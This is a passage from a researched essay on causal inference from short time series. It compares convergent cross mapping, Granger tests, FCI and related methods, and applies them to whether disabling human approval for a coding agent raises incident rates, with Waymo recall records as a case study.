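The same two researchers were also critics in the best-known argument about CCM. In *Global environmental drivers of influenza* (2016), Deyle and colleagues used CCM to study why influenza is seasonal. In temperate countries, outbreaks correlate well with temperature and with absolute humidity, the amount of water vapour in the air. In the tropics, where the climate varies less over the year, the correlations are weaker. They found that absolute humidity drives influenza in both regions, as does temperature to a lesser extent. They also found that the effect of humidity changes at around 75°F (24°C), which could explain why simple correlations differ between countries.

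Baskerville and Cobey replied in a letter titled "Does influenza drive absolute humidity?" *Refuting Causal Relations in Epidemiological Time Series* (Daon, Parag and colleagues, 2023) recounts that the same method also suggested that influenza affects the weather. The defenders answered that the critics had mistaken synchrony for causation. Influenza follows the seasons so closely that humidity can be used to recover it, even if influenza has no effect on humidity.

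The defenders could dismiss the link from influenza to humidity only because we already know that influenza doesn't change the weather. They are right that a false link in one direction doesn't disprove a link in the other, and other research has also shown that humidity affects how influenza spreads. But the same synchrony could also have helped produce the link from humidity to influenza, so the CCM result was weaker evidence for humidity's effect than it first seemed.

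Nobody has equally firm knowledge about AI. If CCM indicated that incidents drive the use of agents without approval, synchrony might have produced the result, or the effect might be real, since users may change their settings after an incident.

Later data haven't made the humidity result more secure. *Ozone as an environmental driver of influenza* compares three methods on weekly data from US states between 2010 and 2015. A regression and a causal discovery algorithm called PCMCI+ both detected less influenza one week after humid weather. CCM did not, because its p-value of 0.014 was above the study's threshold. All three methods detected less influenza one week after high ozone levels. This agreement suggests that the ozone result doesn't depend on the choice of method, but a driver that all three analyses left out could still explain it.

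### Negative controls

Epidemiologists often check for hidden drivers with a negative control, such as an outcome that the suspected cause can't affect but the hidden driver probably would. For example, studies had found that older people vaccinated against influenza were much less likely to die in winter. In 2006, Lisa Jackson and colleagues looked at deaths before the influenza season began, when the vaccine could not yet have prevented any. Vaccinated people were already much less likely to die, which suggested that healthier people were more likely to get vaccinated.

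The coding agent might have a read-only mode, in which it can explain code but can't change it. Approval settings make no difference in that mode, but the agent could still cause an incident by revealing a password in an answer. If past values of X also improved forecasts of these incidents, the analyst would have good reason to suspect that something else was driving both series. In the release example, past values of X would also reduce the forecast error variance from 2 to 1.5 for a control that responds to Z in the same way as Y.

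The analyst can also replace the suspected cause, X, with another variable. Suppose users tend to open the settings menu after a new release, and some switch to a dark colour theme. If the share of users with the dark theme predicts deleted files as well as X does, the prediction from X is weak evidence that missing approvals cause the deletions.

A control can reveal a hidden driver only if that driver also affects the control. Media attention would probably increase reports of both deleted files and revealed passwords, so the password incidents in read-only sessions could expose it. Harder jobs might lead to more deleted files without affecting passwords, and the control would then show no sign of the driver. The analyst must also assume that X can't affect the control, which could be wrong if people who get used to working without approval also become careless about what they paste into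 read-only sessions.

### Algorithms that allow for hidden causes

Some algorithms use the relationships among several series to try to infer whether a hidden driver exists. They test for conditional independence, which means that two variables stop being related once the analyst accounts for others. Many algorithms that use conditional independence assume that the data include every common cause, but fast causal inference (FCI) does not. In FCI's output, a double-headed arrow means that two variables share a hidden cause, and a circle at the end of an arrow means that the data are not enough to tell whether they do.

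With only X and Y from the release example, FCI would leave a circle at the X end of the edge between them. Last week's X is related to this week's Y, and Y can't have caused X because it came later, but either a direct effect of X on Y or a hidden driver of both could produce that relationship.

A third series could settle the question. Suppose the company shows users a tip about switching off approval, and the number of tips, W, varies weekly for reasons unrelated to releases. More tips raise X. If X caused incidents, Y, more tips should eventually lead to more incidents. If W is related to X, and X is related to Y, but W is unrelated to Y, the algorithm's output is that X doesn't cause Y and that a hidden driver connects them.

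This conclusion relies on an assumption called faithfulness, which rules out effects that cancel exactly. The earlier case in which releases made the agent safer violates this assumption, because X caused incidents but was uncorrelated with them. An algorithm given only X and Y would find no connection. Exact cancellation is unlikely, but in a short series partial cancellation can make a real effect too weak to detect.

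Suzuki and colleagues describe three versions of FCI for time series. tsFCI handles nonlinear relationships but not effects within a single time step, SVAR-FCI handles effects within a single time step but not nonlinear relationships, and LPCMCI handles both. The first two perform worse than Granger tests on series of the length ecologists usually have, which is rarely hundreds of points. LPCMCI is better at detecting real effects, but its developers tested it on series of 500 points, which the coding-agent company would need almost ten years to collect at one point per week.

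### Tests that compare dimensions

Another group of tests comes from the same theory as CCM. If X drives Y, the attractor reconstructed from Y must contain the dynamics of both, so it should have at least as many dimensions as the attractor reconstructed from X. Daon and colleagues use this to reject false links with a method called BCAD, which estimates the dimension of each attractor from 200 random resamples of the reconstructed states. If Y's attractor has significantly fewer dimensions than X's, BCAD rejects the claim that X drives Y.

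Daon and colleagues tested BCAD on simulations of two strains with a shared environmental driver, and on influenza and weather data from 48 US states. In both cases, it rejected most of the false links that CCM had found and rarely rejected true ones. *False Causes, Meet Attractor Dimension* (Daon, 2025), which introduces the published paper and its code, argues that "refuting matters as much as linking". But BCAD can't establish that a link is real, since it may fail to reject a false link when the evidence against it is weak.

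Telcs, Kurbucz and Jakovác (2025), in *Unified causality analysis based on the degrees of freedom*, go further and try to detect the hidden driver itself. They count degrees of freedom, the number of starting values that determine how a series will develop, or the probabilities of how it will develop if chance plays a part. In the simplest case, X, Y and Z each contribute one:

| True relationship | X alone | Y alone | X and Y together |
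|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| X drives Y | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Y drives X | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Each drives the other | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Hidden Z drives both | 2 | 2 | 3 |

If X drives Y, the future of Y depends on the starting values of X and Y. If a hidden Z drives both, each series depends on its own starting value and Z's, so the pair has three degrees of freedom, one for each starting value. BCAD compares only X alone with Y alone, so it would reject neither direction when a hidden driver gives both series the same number of degrees of freedom. Telcs and colleagues' method can separate a hidden driver from feedback, but only if the analyst can tell two degrees of freedom from three in noisy data.

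The method also assumes that the relationships stay the same over time, that each effect arrives after one time step, and that the information a driver passes on isn't independent noise. The release example violates the last two assumptions, because Z takes two weeks to affect Y and is independent noise. Telcs and colleagues address some cases of more complicated delays and noise-like drivers in separate work.

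They also describe a case that no method can resolve from X and Y alone. If Z drives both series and X also drives Y, an analyst may detect the effect of X but not Z. The coding agent may well be such a case, with a stronger model bringing harder jobs and the missing approvals making mistakes on those jobs more likely. The company could then correctly conclude that X drives Y and still not know how much of the rise from 4 to 6 incidents per million sessions restoring approval would reverse.

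## What if the industry changes faster than the data accumulate?

Even if the company measured every common driver, both methods would still require the relationship between usage and incidents to stay the same throughout the record. Few AI products go two years without changing. A long record may therefore cover several different systems, and shortening it to avoid this may leave too little data to detect anything.

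### Why unrelated growing series look linked

Any two series that rise steadily will correlate, because both are low early in the record and high late in it. The same thing happens to series with no built-in direction, such as random walks. In a random walk, each value is the previous value plus a random step, so the series can wander far from where it started. Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, simulated pairs of unrelated random walks, each 50 points long, and fitted a straight line to predict one walk from the other.

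At the usual 5% threshold, a standard test should find a link in about 5 of every 100 pairs of unrelated series. When Granger and Newbold tested pairs of unrelated random walks, they found a link 76% of the time. With five unrelated random walks as predictors instead of one, the figure rose to 96%.

The test fails because it treats every point as separate evidence, although two random walks that happen to drift the same way produce a long run of points that agree. The test divides the slope of the line by its standard error and treats a ratio above about 2 as significant. For unrelated series the ratio should average 0.8, but in the simulations it averaged 4.5. Granger and Newbold calculated that the threshold for such data should be 11.2 instead.

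They also cite a regression of British consumption on the money supply and one category of spending between 1947 and 1962. It explained 99% of the variation in the level of consumption but none of the variation in its yearly changes.

Collecting more data makes this worse. Granger, Hyung and Jeon (1998), in *Spurious Regressions with Stationary Series*, found false links between 77% of random walks with 100 points and 98% of those with 10,000. They also found false links between stationary series. If a and b are the shares of each series that carry over from one step to the next, the ratio for unrelated series has a standard deviation of

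√((1 + ab) ÷ (1 − ab))

The test works properly only if this value is 1, which it is when either share is zero. If both shares are 0.75, the value is 1.89, and about 30% of unrelated pairs look linked however long the series are.

A Granger test is less vulnerable because it includes Y's own past values, the remedy Granger and colleagues recommend. But the usual thresholds for F can still be wrong if the series are random walks. Toda and Phillips (1993), in *Vector Autoregressions and Causality*, worked out when those thresholds are valid for Granger tests on undifferenced series and called the results "not encouraging".

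### Four kinds of change

A series can fail to be stationary in several ways, and a relationship between two series can change even when neither series looks unusual.

| Kind of change | Equation for the incident rate Y | Example for the coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Trend | Y(t) = c + bt + noise | Users give the agent slightly harder jobs every week |
| Random walk | Y(t) = Y(t − 1) + noise | Each weekly update makes the agent permanently a little safer or riskier |
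| Structural break in the average | Y(t) = c + noise, with a new c after some date | A new model raises the rate from 4 to 6 per million within a week |
| Change in the effect of X | Y(t) = c + aX(t − 1) + noise, with a new a after some date | A new safeguard blocks most dangerous commands, so human approval matters less |

A new definition of an incident can also produce a break in the average.

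Subtracting a fitted line can remove a trend, but it doesn't make a random walk stationary, and whether to subtract one can change the conclusion. *Interpreting the evidence on money income causality* describes an example from the dispute over whether money drives national income. Adding an interest rate to the regression had removed most of money's predictive role, but much of it returned when several economists added a time trend. The paper also describes how evidence for one version of the link weakened when researchers left out the 1980s.

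### Repairs and their costs

Analysts usually start by checking for a random walk. The augmented Dickey–Fuller (ADF) test fits the equation

Y(t) − Y(t − 1) = c + gY(t − 1) + terms for past changes + error

If g is zero, the level of Y doesn't affect its next change, as in a random walk. If g is negative, Y tends to return towards its average. The starting assumption of the ADF test is that Y is a random walk, while that of the KPSS test is that Y is stationary. The KPSS test adds up the deviations from the average week by week and rejects stationarity if the running total gets too far from zero. If neither test rejects its starting assumption, the data can't settle whether Y is stationary.

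Short records often can't settle whether a series is stationary. Suppose 90% of any deviation in Y carries over to the next week, so that g is −0.1 and the series is stationary. With 104 weeks of data, g would typically lie roughly 2.3 standard errors below zero, but the ADF test requires nearly 3 to reject a random walk. With 26 weeks, g would lie only about 1.2 standard errors below zero. A single lasting jump can also mislead the test, because it resembles the permanent shocks of a random walk. The new default alone might lead the test to classify X as a random walk.

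**Differencing** replaces each value with its change since the previous week, which turns a random walk into a series of unrelated steps. In Granger and Newbold's simulations, it reduced false links between single pairs from 76% to 8%. It worked less well when they added measurement noise to the random walks, with false links in 7% to 13% of cases. They recommended differencing for highly persistent series but warned against treating it as a cure-all.

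For the coding agent, differencing would discard most of the useful information. With 5 million sessions a week, chance moves each week's Y by about 1 incident per million. Y's average over the 39 weeks after the rise would be 2 per million higher than its average over the 65 weeks before it, about ten times the standard error of that difference. In the differenced series, the rise appears only once, as a change of 2 per million, when chance alone typically produces weekly changes of about 1.4.

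**Cointegration** describes two series that each wander but never move far apart. For example, the logarithms of the incident and session counts could both be random walks while the gap between them stayed near a constant, which would make the incident rate stationary. An error-correction model forecasts changes partly from how far the current gap is from its usual size, information that differencing alone would lose. However, the model requires the usual gap to stay the same, and a product that becomes safer per session changes it.

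*Statistical inference in vector autoregressions with possibly integrated processes* (Toda and Yamamoto, 1995) proposed a procedure that doesn't require the analyst to know which series are random walks. The analyst chooses the number of lags as usual, then adds one extra lag for each time the most persistent series might need to be differenced, usually once. The analyst keeps the extra lags in the equation but doesn't test them. With two ordinary lags, the equation for the coding agent would include three lags of X and three of Y, but the test would check only the coefficients on the first two lags of X. The usual thresholds then apply in large samples.

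The extra lag can hide a real effect. Estima's *Toda-Yamamoto Causality Test* simulates a random walk X and a series Y that closes 2.5% of the gap between them at each step. With 500 points, a standard Granger test detected the effect of X about 80% of the time, and the Toda-Yamamoto version about 10%. X changes so slowly that the untested lag contains nearly the same information as the tested one. Estima considers the procedure fundamentally flawed, but acknowledges that it can detect effects when the series aren't cointegrated. The test could miss a real effect for the same reason if incidents respond gradually to users' changing habits.

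### When the effect itself changes

Suzuki and colleagues use the term "causal stationary" for relationships that stay the same over time, even if the averages or variability of the series change. The reverse is also possible. Suppose X varies randomly around its average with a variance of 1, and both series are deviations from their averages, in arbitrary units:

- weeks 1 to 52: Y(t) = 0.5X(t − 1) + noise
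- weeks 53 to 104: Y(t) = −0.5X(t − 1) + noise

If the noise also has a variance of 1, the variance of Y is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25 in both years. Y also averages zero in both years and never depends on its own past, so the ADF and KPSS tests should not flag either series. Yet raising X causes more incidents in the first year and fewer in the second, and a Granger test on the full record would estimate an effect near zero.

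The effect of removing human approval could reverse in this way. In the first year, careful users might catch mistakes when prompted for approval. In the second, they might approve everything, and the prompts might lead them to trust actions they would otherwise have checked.

Rossi and Wang (2019), in *VAR-based Granger-causality Test in the Presence of Instabilities*, give a similar example in which the effect is 2/3 for the first third of the record and −1/3 for the rest. The effect averages zero over the whole record, so the standard test can miss it even in a very long series. Their tests check whether the effect is zero at every date, using both the average effect and a comparison of the effect before and after each possible date of change.

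They applied these tests to quarterly US data from 1959 to 2000. A standard test of whether interest rates help forecast inflation gave a p-value of 0.22, but three of the four new tests gave 0.03 or less. For unemployment as a predictor of inflation, the p-value rose from 0.01 with the standard test to between 0.06 and 0.08 with the new ones. By default, the new tests exclude possible break dates in the first and last 15% of the record. For the coding agent, that would exclude about 16 weeks at each end, including the most recent changes, which the company might care about most.

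Another approach repeats the Granger test over different stretches of the record. Baum, Hurn and Otero (2022), in *Testing for time-varying Granger causality*, describe three versions:

- An expanding window always starts in the first week and adds one week at a time.
- A rolling window keeps the same length and moves forward one week at a time.
- A recursive evolving window tries every possible starting week for each end week, subject to a minimum length, and keeps the largest test statistic.

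Their software sets the window to 20% of the sample by default. That is more than 12 years in their example, which uses 732 months of American data, but it would be only 20 weeks for the coding agent. The recursive version would run 3,655 overlapping tests on the 104 weeks, so some would exceed an ordinary threshold by chance. The software therefore simulates data without the effect to find a stricter threshold, which makes weak effects harder to detect.

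The choice of time window can change the result of a Granger test. *Causal change detection in possibly integrated systems* (Shi, Hurn and Phillips, 2020) re-examines the relationship between money and income in the United States from 1959 to 2014. The rolling and recursive versions of the test detected Granger causality from money to income during the 1980s, but the expanding version detected none in any period. In simulations, the recursive version was the most reliable and the expanding version the least.

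Shorter windows can follow a changing effect more closely, but they also tend to make it look stronger. *Spatio-temporal Granger causality* (2012) simulated a system whose causal links changed continuously and analyzed it in windows of 50, 200 and 400 points. The 50-point windows fitted best and gave the highest estimates of Granger causality. So if a 20-week window gives a higher estimate than a two-year record, that isn't evidence that the effect has grown.

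### Neighbours from an earlier period

CCM has a similar problem. It estimates X for one week from other weeks in which Y had a similar history, and Suzuki and colleagues point out that it chooses those weeks by how similar they are, not by how close they are in time. If the system has changed, a week from before the change may match the history of Y but have a different value of X, which would make the estimate less accurate.

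Suppose that a rate of 5 incidents per million used to occur when 30% of sessions ran without approval. After the company adds a safeguard, the same rate occurs at 50%. The analyst tries to recover X for a recent week and finds four equally close neighbours, three from before the safeguard and one from after it. The estimate is

(3 × 30 + 50) ÷ 4 = 35%

although the true value is 50%. Adding more old data would supply more outdated neighbours, so cross-map skill could fall as the library grows. The analyst might then conclude that X doesn't drive Y, even though it did so both before and after the safeguard.

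Yuan and Shou pass on a recommendation to colour each point of the reconstructed attractor by its date. If the colours mix, the system keeps returning to earlier states. If recent points form a separate cluster, the system has probably moved away from those states. The analyst could then use only the recent points, but 26 weeks of data with an embedding dimension of 3 give just 24 delay vectors. Excluding those that share a week with the target leaves about 19, so the four nearest neighbours would make up a fifth of the library and might not be close to the target.

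Abraham and colleagues judged that deepfake incidents had undergone an irreversible shift, in which case CCM would find no useful neighbours for recent months in the older data. They saw cycles of crisis and recovery in driverless-car incidents, which would suit CCM better, but that series has only 75 incidents.

### How much can 26 weeks show?

Analysts assume that relationships stay constant partly because they need long records. *Dynamic Window-level Granger Causality of Multi-channel Time Series* (2020) explains that this assumption lets them use series long enough to distinguish causal links from random correlations. According to Suzuki and colleagues, the developers of transfer entropy and a later multivariate version tested both methods on at least 1,000 data points. Collecting 1,000 weekly points would take 19 years.

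AI products and their use change much faster. Anthropic gave a week's notice before changing Claude Code's default, Waymo's total driverless miles roughly doubled in seven months, and ChatGPT's weekly users nearly tripled during 2025. At ChatGPT's rate, the user base grows by about three-quarters in six months, so at least 43% of the users at the end weren't using the product at the start. The population at risk can therefore change substantially even if the model doesn't.

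Suppose each generation of the coding agent lasts six months, which gives 26 weekly points. A Granger test with four lags of both series and a constant has nine coefficients. The first four weeks lack a complete set of lags, so the analyst must estimate those coefficients from 22 weeks. To be significant at the 5% level, F must exceed about 3.2, which means the past of X must remove about 49% of the squared forecast error. With all 104 weeks, removing about 10% would be enough. The test can therefore detect much weaker effects in the longer record, but that record spans four generations of the product.

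Daily data would give about 180 points per generation. They would help with effects that arrive within a day or two, but each day would have fewer incidents, so the rate would be noisier. With 5 million sessions a week, chance would typically move the daily rate by about 2.6 per million, compared with 1 per million for the weekly rate. Daily data also wouldn't help with a practice that changes only once per generation.

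### One switch is one event

The new default in week 60 is a single event, even though the company has 104 weeks of data. The weeks before and after it help measure how much the incident rate changed, but they don't provide more examples of what happens when the default changes.

Suppose that other changes, such as new customers or new tools, raise the incident rate four times over the two years, at random dates. The chance that at least one of these falls within the ten weeks after week 60 is

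1 − (94 ÷ 104)⁴ = about 33%

Recording incidents every hour, or continuing for another two years at the same default, would not change this chance. The extra data would make it more certain that the rate rose, but wouldn't show whether the default or something else raised it.

Repeated switches would be much more informative. Suppose the company turned the default on three times and off three times, on dates unrelated to anything else that affects incidents, and that rises and falls in the rate with other causes were equally common. The chance that each of the six switches would be followed within ten weeks by a change in the expected direction that it didn't cause is about (1/3)⁶, or 1 in 700.

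Neither method can estimate a repeated pattern from a single switch. In a Granger regression, X mostly separates the weeks before the switch from the weeks after it. In CCM, the reconstructed attractor has an early part and a late part, and the trajectory never returns to the early part. The small weekly movements of X do repeat, but they come from users who chose the setting themselves rather than from a new default. The company would do better to use a design made for a change at a known date, in this case week 60.

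### Pooling products, regions or customers

The company could pool data from its many customers, each with its own X and Y. Twenty customers observed for 26 weeks give 520 customer-weeks, and if the customers were independent, the estimated effect would be about √20, or 4.5, times as precise as with one customer. *New on SSC*, an announcement of statistical software, describes a Granger test published by Juodis, Karavias and Sarafidis in 2021 that pools many series and can detect effects whose size varies between them.

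Customers are rarely independent, because a new model or a news story affects many of them at once. If r is the correlation between the errors of any two customers, the number of independent customers that N customers are worth, when estimating an average, is

N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)r)

For 20 customers, this is about 7 if r is 0.1 and about 2 if r is 0.5. If the default changes for everyone in week 60, pooling gives 20 observations of the same event. Differences between customers' averages are easy to allow for, but shared shocks to the incident rate are much harder to separate from a shared change in the default.

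Yuan and Shou describe a check for cases with about 20 or more independent trials that have no systematic differences. The analyst correlates X and Y within each trial, then compares the results with correlations between X from one trial and Y from another. For the coding agent, each customer would be a trial. If customers' approvals correlate as strongly with other customers' incidents as with their own, a shared trend or release could explain the correlation. The check can't rule out causes specific to one customer, such as a risky project that both leads users to turn off approval and causes more incidents.

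Pooling also assumes that the customers are similar enough for a common estimate to be useful. Running without approval might be harmless for a company that tests code on disposable copies and dangerous for a hospital that runs it on live records. An accurate average effect could still be a poor guide for either. Companies may also count incidents differently, which makes it harder to combine their products, and combining several generations of one product assumes that X had the same effect in each.

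The assumption is stricter for CCM. An analyst could combine the delay vectors of 20 customers into a library of 480, as ecologists have done with short series from different places. But each vector must come from a single customer, and all the customers must follow nearly the same dynamics. If their dynamics differ, a neighbour from another customer can be as misleading as one from an earlier period.

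Pooling would help most if the company introduced the new default for different customers in different weeks. It could then compare several switches, provided it hadn't chosen the dates based on how many incidents each customer was having.

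## What if deployment practice responds to incidents?

Companies often time deployment changes around past or expected incidents. They tighten a control after something goes wrong, or before a launch they expect to be risky, and loosen it when the product seems safe. Ashley and colleagues faced the same difficulty when studying advertising. Firms often base advertising budgets on sales or profits, so a correlation between advertising and consumer spending could mean that advertising affects spending, that spending affects advertising, or both.

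### Incidents that change practice

Waymo's freeway service shows how quickly incidents can change practice. On 18 May 2026, seven of its driverless cars entered freeway lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. A company safety committee restricted freeway driving the next day, according to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo updated the software in June and resumed freeway trips over the summer.

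The problem returned in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) counts eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Another car tried to get around police vehicles that were holding back traffic. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, and that Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets. The cars were still off the freeways as of 30 November. Rivers describes this as Waymo's remedy until it is confident about how the cars will handle closed lanes.

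Freeway driving made these incidents possible, and Waymo stopped it in response to them. A vector autoregression, in which each series can help predict the other, can represent this feedback if the data are recorded at short enough intervals. But Waymo's committee acted within a day. In monthly data, May 2026 would contain both the incidents and the restriction, so an analyst couldn't tell which came first.

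Reporting delays can reverse the apparent order of incidents and the responses to them. Waymo submitted its recall report on 2 July, so an analyst who dated the May incidents by that report would place the restriction six weeks before the incidents that led to it.

When a company stops a practice, it also stops collecting evidence about it. If its cars drive no freeway miles, the rate of incidents per freeway mile is undefined. A company that allows a practice only while it seems safe will collect data on it mostly from safe periods. If the coding-agent company restored human approval whenever customers began risky projects, the weeks without approval would have few incidents because the work was less risky, and running without approval would look safer than it is.

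Simple comparisons of incidents before and after a change can mislead too. Suppose human approval has no effect, the true rate stays at 5 incidents per million sessions, and chance typically moves the weekly rate by 1. The company requires more approval after any week above 6. Those weeks average about 6.5 and the weeks after them average 5, so each added requirement seems to prevent 1.5 incidents per million sessions. A Granger test would usually avoid this mistake, because the change in approval doesn't improve the forecast of incidents. The test is more likely to fail when the company responds to information that isn't in the incident series.

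### Safeguards that come before the danger

A company often learns of a danger from near misses, internal tests or its own launch calendar before the danger causes any incidents. Let S be the share of sessions in which a person approves each action, so S is 100% minus X. Suppose that every 10 percentage points of S prevent 1 incident per million sessions the following week.

In ordinary weeks S is 50% and the incident rate Y is 4 per million. Occasionally the company launches a tool, such as one for editing databases, that would raise Y to 10 for a week. It prepares by raising S to 80% the week before, so Y reaches only 7.

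The extra approval prevents 3 incidents per million. But an analyst who has only S and Y will find that Y rises from 4 to 7 whenever S has risen from 50% to 80%, and will estimate that every 10 points of approval add 1 incident per million, when they actually prevent 1.

Adding the launch dates to the equation solves the problem only if the company's preparations vary. If S rises to 80% before every launch and at no other time, no regression can separate the effect of the approval from the effect of the launch. The analyst needs some launches with less preparation, or some weeks of extra approval without a launch.

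### When successful control hides its own effect

A good thermostat burns more fuel on cold days and keeps the house at 20°C. Someone who recorded only fuel use and indoor temperature would find no relationship between them, and might conclude that the heating doesn't work. A company that controls incidents well can create the same impression:

Y(t) = R(t) − bS(t − 1) + u(t)

Here R is the incident rate that would occur without any human approval, b is the effect of each percentage point of approval, and u is chance. Y and R are both measured relative to the company's target of 4 incidents per million. In week t − 1, the company forecasts R(t) and sets S so that bS(t − 1) equals the forecast. Call the forecast F(t − 1) and its error v(t), so that R(t) = F(t − 1) + v(t). Then

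Y(t) = F(t − 1) + v(t) − F(t − 1) + u(t) = v(t) + u(t)

S has dropped out of the equation. If the forecast uses all the information available in week t − 1, nothing known that week can predict v(t) or u(t). Past values of S are therefore useless for forecasting Y, even though raising S by one point would lower Y by b. With b at 0.1, three weeks might look like this, in incidents per million sessions:

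| Forecast rate without approval | S | Incidents prevented | Expected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20% | 2 | 4 |
| 10 | 60% | 6 | 4 |
| 14 | 100% | 10 | 4 |

S varies from 20% to 100% while the expected rate stays at 4. If the company concluded that approval was pointless and cut S to 20% in a week like the last one, the expected rate would rise to 12.

Convergent cross mapping wouldn't help if the forecasts depended on launch dates unrelated to past incidents. The history of Y would contain only forecast errors and chance, so an analyst couldn't recover S from it.

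The regression slope depends on how much of the expected risk the company offsets. If it offsets a share k of any change in the forecast, regressing Y on S gives a slope of b(1/k − 1) instead of −b. The true effect of 10 more points of approval is always −1 incident per million, but the estimate would be +1 if the company offset half the risk, as in the launch example. The estimate would be +0.25 if it offset 80%, zero at 100% and −0.2 at 125%.

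### Buiter's dispute with Granger

The economist Willem Buiter examined this problem for government policy in *Granger-causality and Policy Effectiveness* (1984). Economists already knew that the money supply could Granger-cause output even if changing the rule for setting it had no effect on output. The working-paper version, *Granger-Causality and Stabilization Policy* (1981), gives examples of the opposite, in which the rule affects how much output varies but past values of the money supply don't help predict output.

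Granger replied in an unpublished 1986 paper. He didn't dispute that the examples were correct, but called the framework "academic, sterile and quite unrealistic". He argued that real governments don't control their instruments perfectly, may have information the public lacks, and don't have perfect models or clear targets.

Buiter (1986), in *Granger-Causality and Policy Ineffectiveness*, answered by adding these complications. With one policy instrument x and one outcome Y, his equations reduce to

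Y(t) = aY(t − 1) + cx(t) + u(t)

x(t) = gY(t − 1) + e(t)

The term e covers errors in carrying out the policy, changes in its aims and the government's extra information. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

Y(t) = (a + cg)Y(t − 1) + ce(t) + u(t)

Past values of x don't appear in the equation for Y, so x doesn't Granger-cause Y, however large its effect c. Past values of Y do help predict x, so the test results would suggest that the outcome drives the policy and not the reverse. Suppose a is 0.5, so half of any rise in Y would normally last into the next period. A policy with c = −1 and g = 0.5 removes all of that carry-over, but the test doesn't detect its effect.

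This result depends on x affecting Y within the same period. It fails if x contains random errors and takes one period to affect Y, although Buiter wrote that his results hold for any delay. In that case, last period's error affects this period's Y, and last period's x contains information about that error. Past values of x therefore help predict Y, so Granger's objection about imperfect control is stronger than Buiter allowed.

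The predictive value may still be small. Suppose the coding-agent company's planned changes in S have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, and random errors in carrying them out have one of 10 points. If each week's plan is unrelated to the last, a regression of Y on the previous week's S would find only a tenth of the true effect:

10² ÷ (30² + 10²) = 0.1

If forecast errors and chance each typically move Y by 1 incident per million, the analyst would need more than four years of weekly data for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If the company kept its weekly forecasts, the analyst could estimate the full effect by adding them to the regression, and about 20 weeks of data would be enough.

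A negative Granger test doesn't show that a policy is ineffective. Buiter was right about this, but his broader conclusion, that Granger tests are of no use for judging whether a policy works, goes too far for delayed effects. Granger had come close to Buiter's view in 1980, when he remarked that "controllability is a much deeper property than causality". Buiter quotes this remark and describes his own two papers as amplifying it.

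### Seventeen events in the driverless-car record

Abraham and colleagues compared news-based incidents involving driverless cars before and after 17 events. These were three fatal crashes, eight regulatory actions, three company decisions and three deployment milestones. For each event, they compared the average monthly level of incidents in the six months before and after, measured in standard deviations. Some of the results were:

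| Event | Month | Change (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal crash of a Tesla on Autopilot | May 2016 | +0.84 |
| NHTSA's first automated-vehicle policy | September 2016 | −1.17 |
| NHTSA's second automated-vehicle policy | September 2017 | +1.97 |
| Fatal crash of an Uber test car | March 2018 | −0.68 |
| Uber suspends testing | March 2018 | −0.68 |
| Waymo's driverless service in San Francisco | March 2022 | +0.37 |

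None of the 17 changes was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Abraham and colleagues had expected nine of the events to raise incidents, but incidents rose after only three, fell after four and showed no clear change after two. They had expected eight events to reduce incidents, but incidents fell after three, rose after four and showed no clear change after one.

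Abraham and colleagues attribute these mismatches to a "rapid response cycle", in which companies react to a crash so quickly that the following six months contain both the shock and the response. Uber suspended testing within nine days of its fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, so about 95% of the six months after the crash also came after the suspension. The crash and the suspension also fall in the same month, so they have the same score, and monthly data can't separate them.

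The response to Uber's crash was certainly fast, but fast responses aren't needed to explain the mismatches, because the test had little chance of detecting any realistic effect either way. The series averages only 0.62 incidents a month, or about four in six months, with a variance of 0.75. If incidents fell from that average to zero after an event, the t statistic, which compares the change with its expected random variation, would be about 1.8, below the roughly 2.2 needed for significance even before correcting for 17 tests. An increase would have to roughly quadruple the rate to be significant.

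The directions also look much like chance. Three events were followed by no clear change. Of the other 14, six were followed by a change in the expected direction and eight by a change in the opposite one. Coin tosses would produce six or fewer matches out of 14 about 40% of the time. A quick response to crashes wouldn't explain why incidents rose after four of the events that Abraham and colleagues expected to reduce them.

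The comparisons also overlap, because the months between the Tesla crash and NHTSA's first policy count as "after" for the crash and "before" for the policy. A few extra incidents in those months would make it look as if the crash increased incidents and the policy reduced them, even if neither had any effect.

Daily data could separate Uber's crash from its suspension, but a nine-day period would contain only about 0.2 incidents on average. Testing the rapid-response explanation would require a series with much more frequent events, such as companies' own records of near misses.

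### Records of why and when

Waymo's report on its freeway recall includes much that incident series leave out. It describes one incident on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April, in which cars drove past closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. A safety committee began meeting on 20 April and restricted freeway driving. Incidents in May were followed by a second restriction. Waymo then decided on a recall on 8 June, began updating the software on 16 June and began to resume freeway operations on 25 June. An analyst can therefore tell that incidents led to both restrictions.

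The report gives no date for the end of the April restriction, and it attributes the May restriction to "these and other events" without describing the others. The restart date is also ambiguous. *Waymos Are Starting To Run On Freeways Again* (Holt, 2026) reported the restart on 29 July, more than a month after the date in the report. Waymo may have run the cars on freeways before it offered freeway trips to passengers. Researchers who build a time series of freeway use should state whether it measures all freeway driving or only passenger trips.

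Analysts also need dates for software versions, so they can match an incident to the software in use at the time. For example, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, about Waymo cars and school buses, limits the recall to software released on or after 20 August 2025 and before 5 November.

For the coding agent, a useful decision log would record:

- when the company decided on a change, announced it and applied it to each group of users
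- what prompted the change, including near misses and test results
- the company's forecast of incidents with and without the change
- which other changes it made or considered at the same time

Knowing the reasons for changes in practice would help the analyst separate those made because of risk from those made for other purposes. For example, if the company restored approval because of a billing error, the next few weeks would give better evidence of the effect of approval than weeks in which it was responding to danger. Randomised changes of practice would create such comparisons by design.

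The announcement date matters because people may react before a change takes effect. Buiter argues that judging a policy change requires knowing when and how far people anticipated it, whether they thought it would last, and how confident they were. The company could survey its users about these expectations, but it couldn't reconstruct them from weekly totals.

*Money-Income Causality* makes a similar case about how to study monetary policy. Because the US central bank examines business conditions before it sets policy, the paper favours detailed historical study of particular episodes, supplemented by regressions. The same approach would suit a company that has changed its approval settings only a few times.

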